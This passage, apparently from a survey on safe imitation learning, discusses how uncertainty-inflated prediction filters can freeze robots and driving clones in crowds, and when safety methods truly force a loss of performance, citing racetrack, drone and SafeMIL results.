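A filter that predicts people's movements can block every way forward, as Trautman and Krause described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), a paper on robots in crowds. In a made-up example, a robot is unsure where an approaching pedestrian will walk, and its uncertainty grows by half a metre to each side for every second it looks ahead. Four seconds ahead, the pedestrian's possible positions span four metres. If the robot treats all these positions as obstacles, it finds no safe path and stops.

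A robot with more accurate predictions can still get stuck in a dense crowd, because the paths people would take if it weren't there may leave no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others make room for them. Trautman and Krause therefore predict the paths of the robot and the people together, so that each can adjust to the others.

This argument doesn't explain why a plain clone stalls, because it never searches for a path that avoids every predicted position. The recordings it learns from may also include cooperation. In Huang and colleagues' aggressive demonstrations, for example, the driver nudged into a junction until other cars yielded.

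The argument does apply to a penalty or filter that doesn't account for how others will react. Such a filter could reject every gap at a busy junction, even if the clone it filters had learned to merge. The argument can also apply to a demonstrator. TransFuser's demonstrator stops if it forecasts a collision, and a clone will copy any needless waits that result.

The safety methods in this section have not been tested on this problem. The racing cars drove alone, the drone avoided fixed boundaries, and the robot arm handled objects on a table. Relying on cooperation is also risky, because a car that expects others to yield can crash when they don't. A fair test would need some drivers who make room and some who refuse.

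### When is the trade-off forced?

A trade-off between safety and performance is unavoidable only if no policy with the same information could be safer without performing worse, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. On the racetrack, the clone with separate correction steps was as fast as the plain clone and had far fewer violations, so the plain clone's violations were not necessary for its speed. The clone with the heavy penalty was both slower and less safe than the plain clone, which suggests that its method was poor.

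Safe recordings with high returns are also evidence that a task doesn't require a safer policy to give up return. In Point-Goal1, safe recordings had 99% of the return of unsafe ones, so the task probably didn't force SafeMIL's 14% loss of return. Low returns in safe recordings don't prove that a safer policy must lose return. In Swimmer-Velocity, safe recordings had only 61% of the return of unsafe ones, yet SafeMIL matched the plain clone's return with about a ninth of the clone's excess cost.

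Some loss of performance is unavoidable when a task rewards what the safety rule limits. A robot rewarded for speed must give up some reward if its fastest pace breaks the speed limit, and the drone could not both complete the demonstrator's circle and keep clear of the boundaries. Slowing down in such cases isn't over-caution by the definition used here, because full speed would be unsafe.

The last few violations may also be harder to remove without losing performance. On the racetrack, only the filtered demonstrator had no violations, and its laps took 1.6% longer than the best clone's (own arithmetic). Nobody has shown whether a driver there could match the clone's pace without any violations.

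A policy that lacks information may have to trade speed for safety where a better-informed policy would not, as in the earlier example of the parked lorry. Researchers can test whether this explains a clone's slowness by retraining it with all the information the demonstrator had and the same safety method. If the clone speeds up and stays as safe, better sensors would help more than a smaller penalty.
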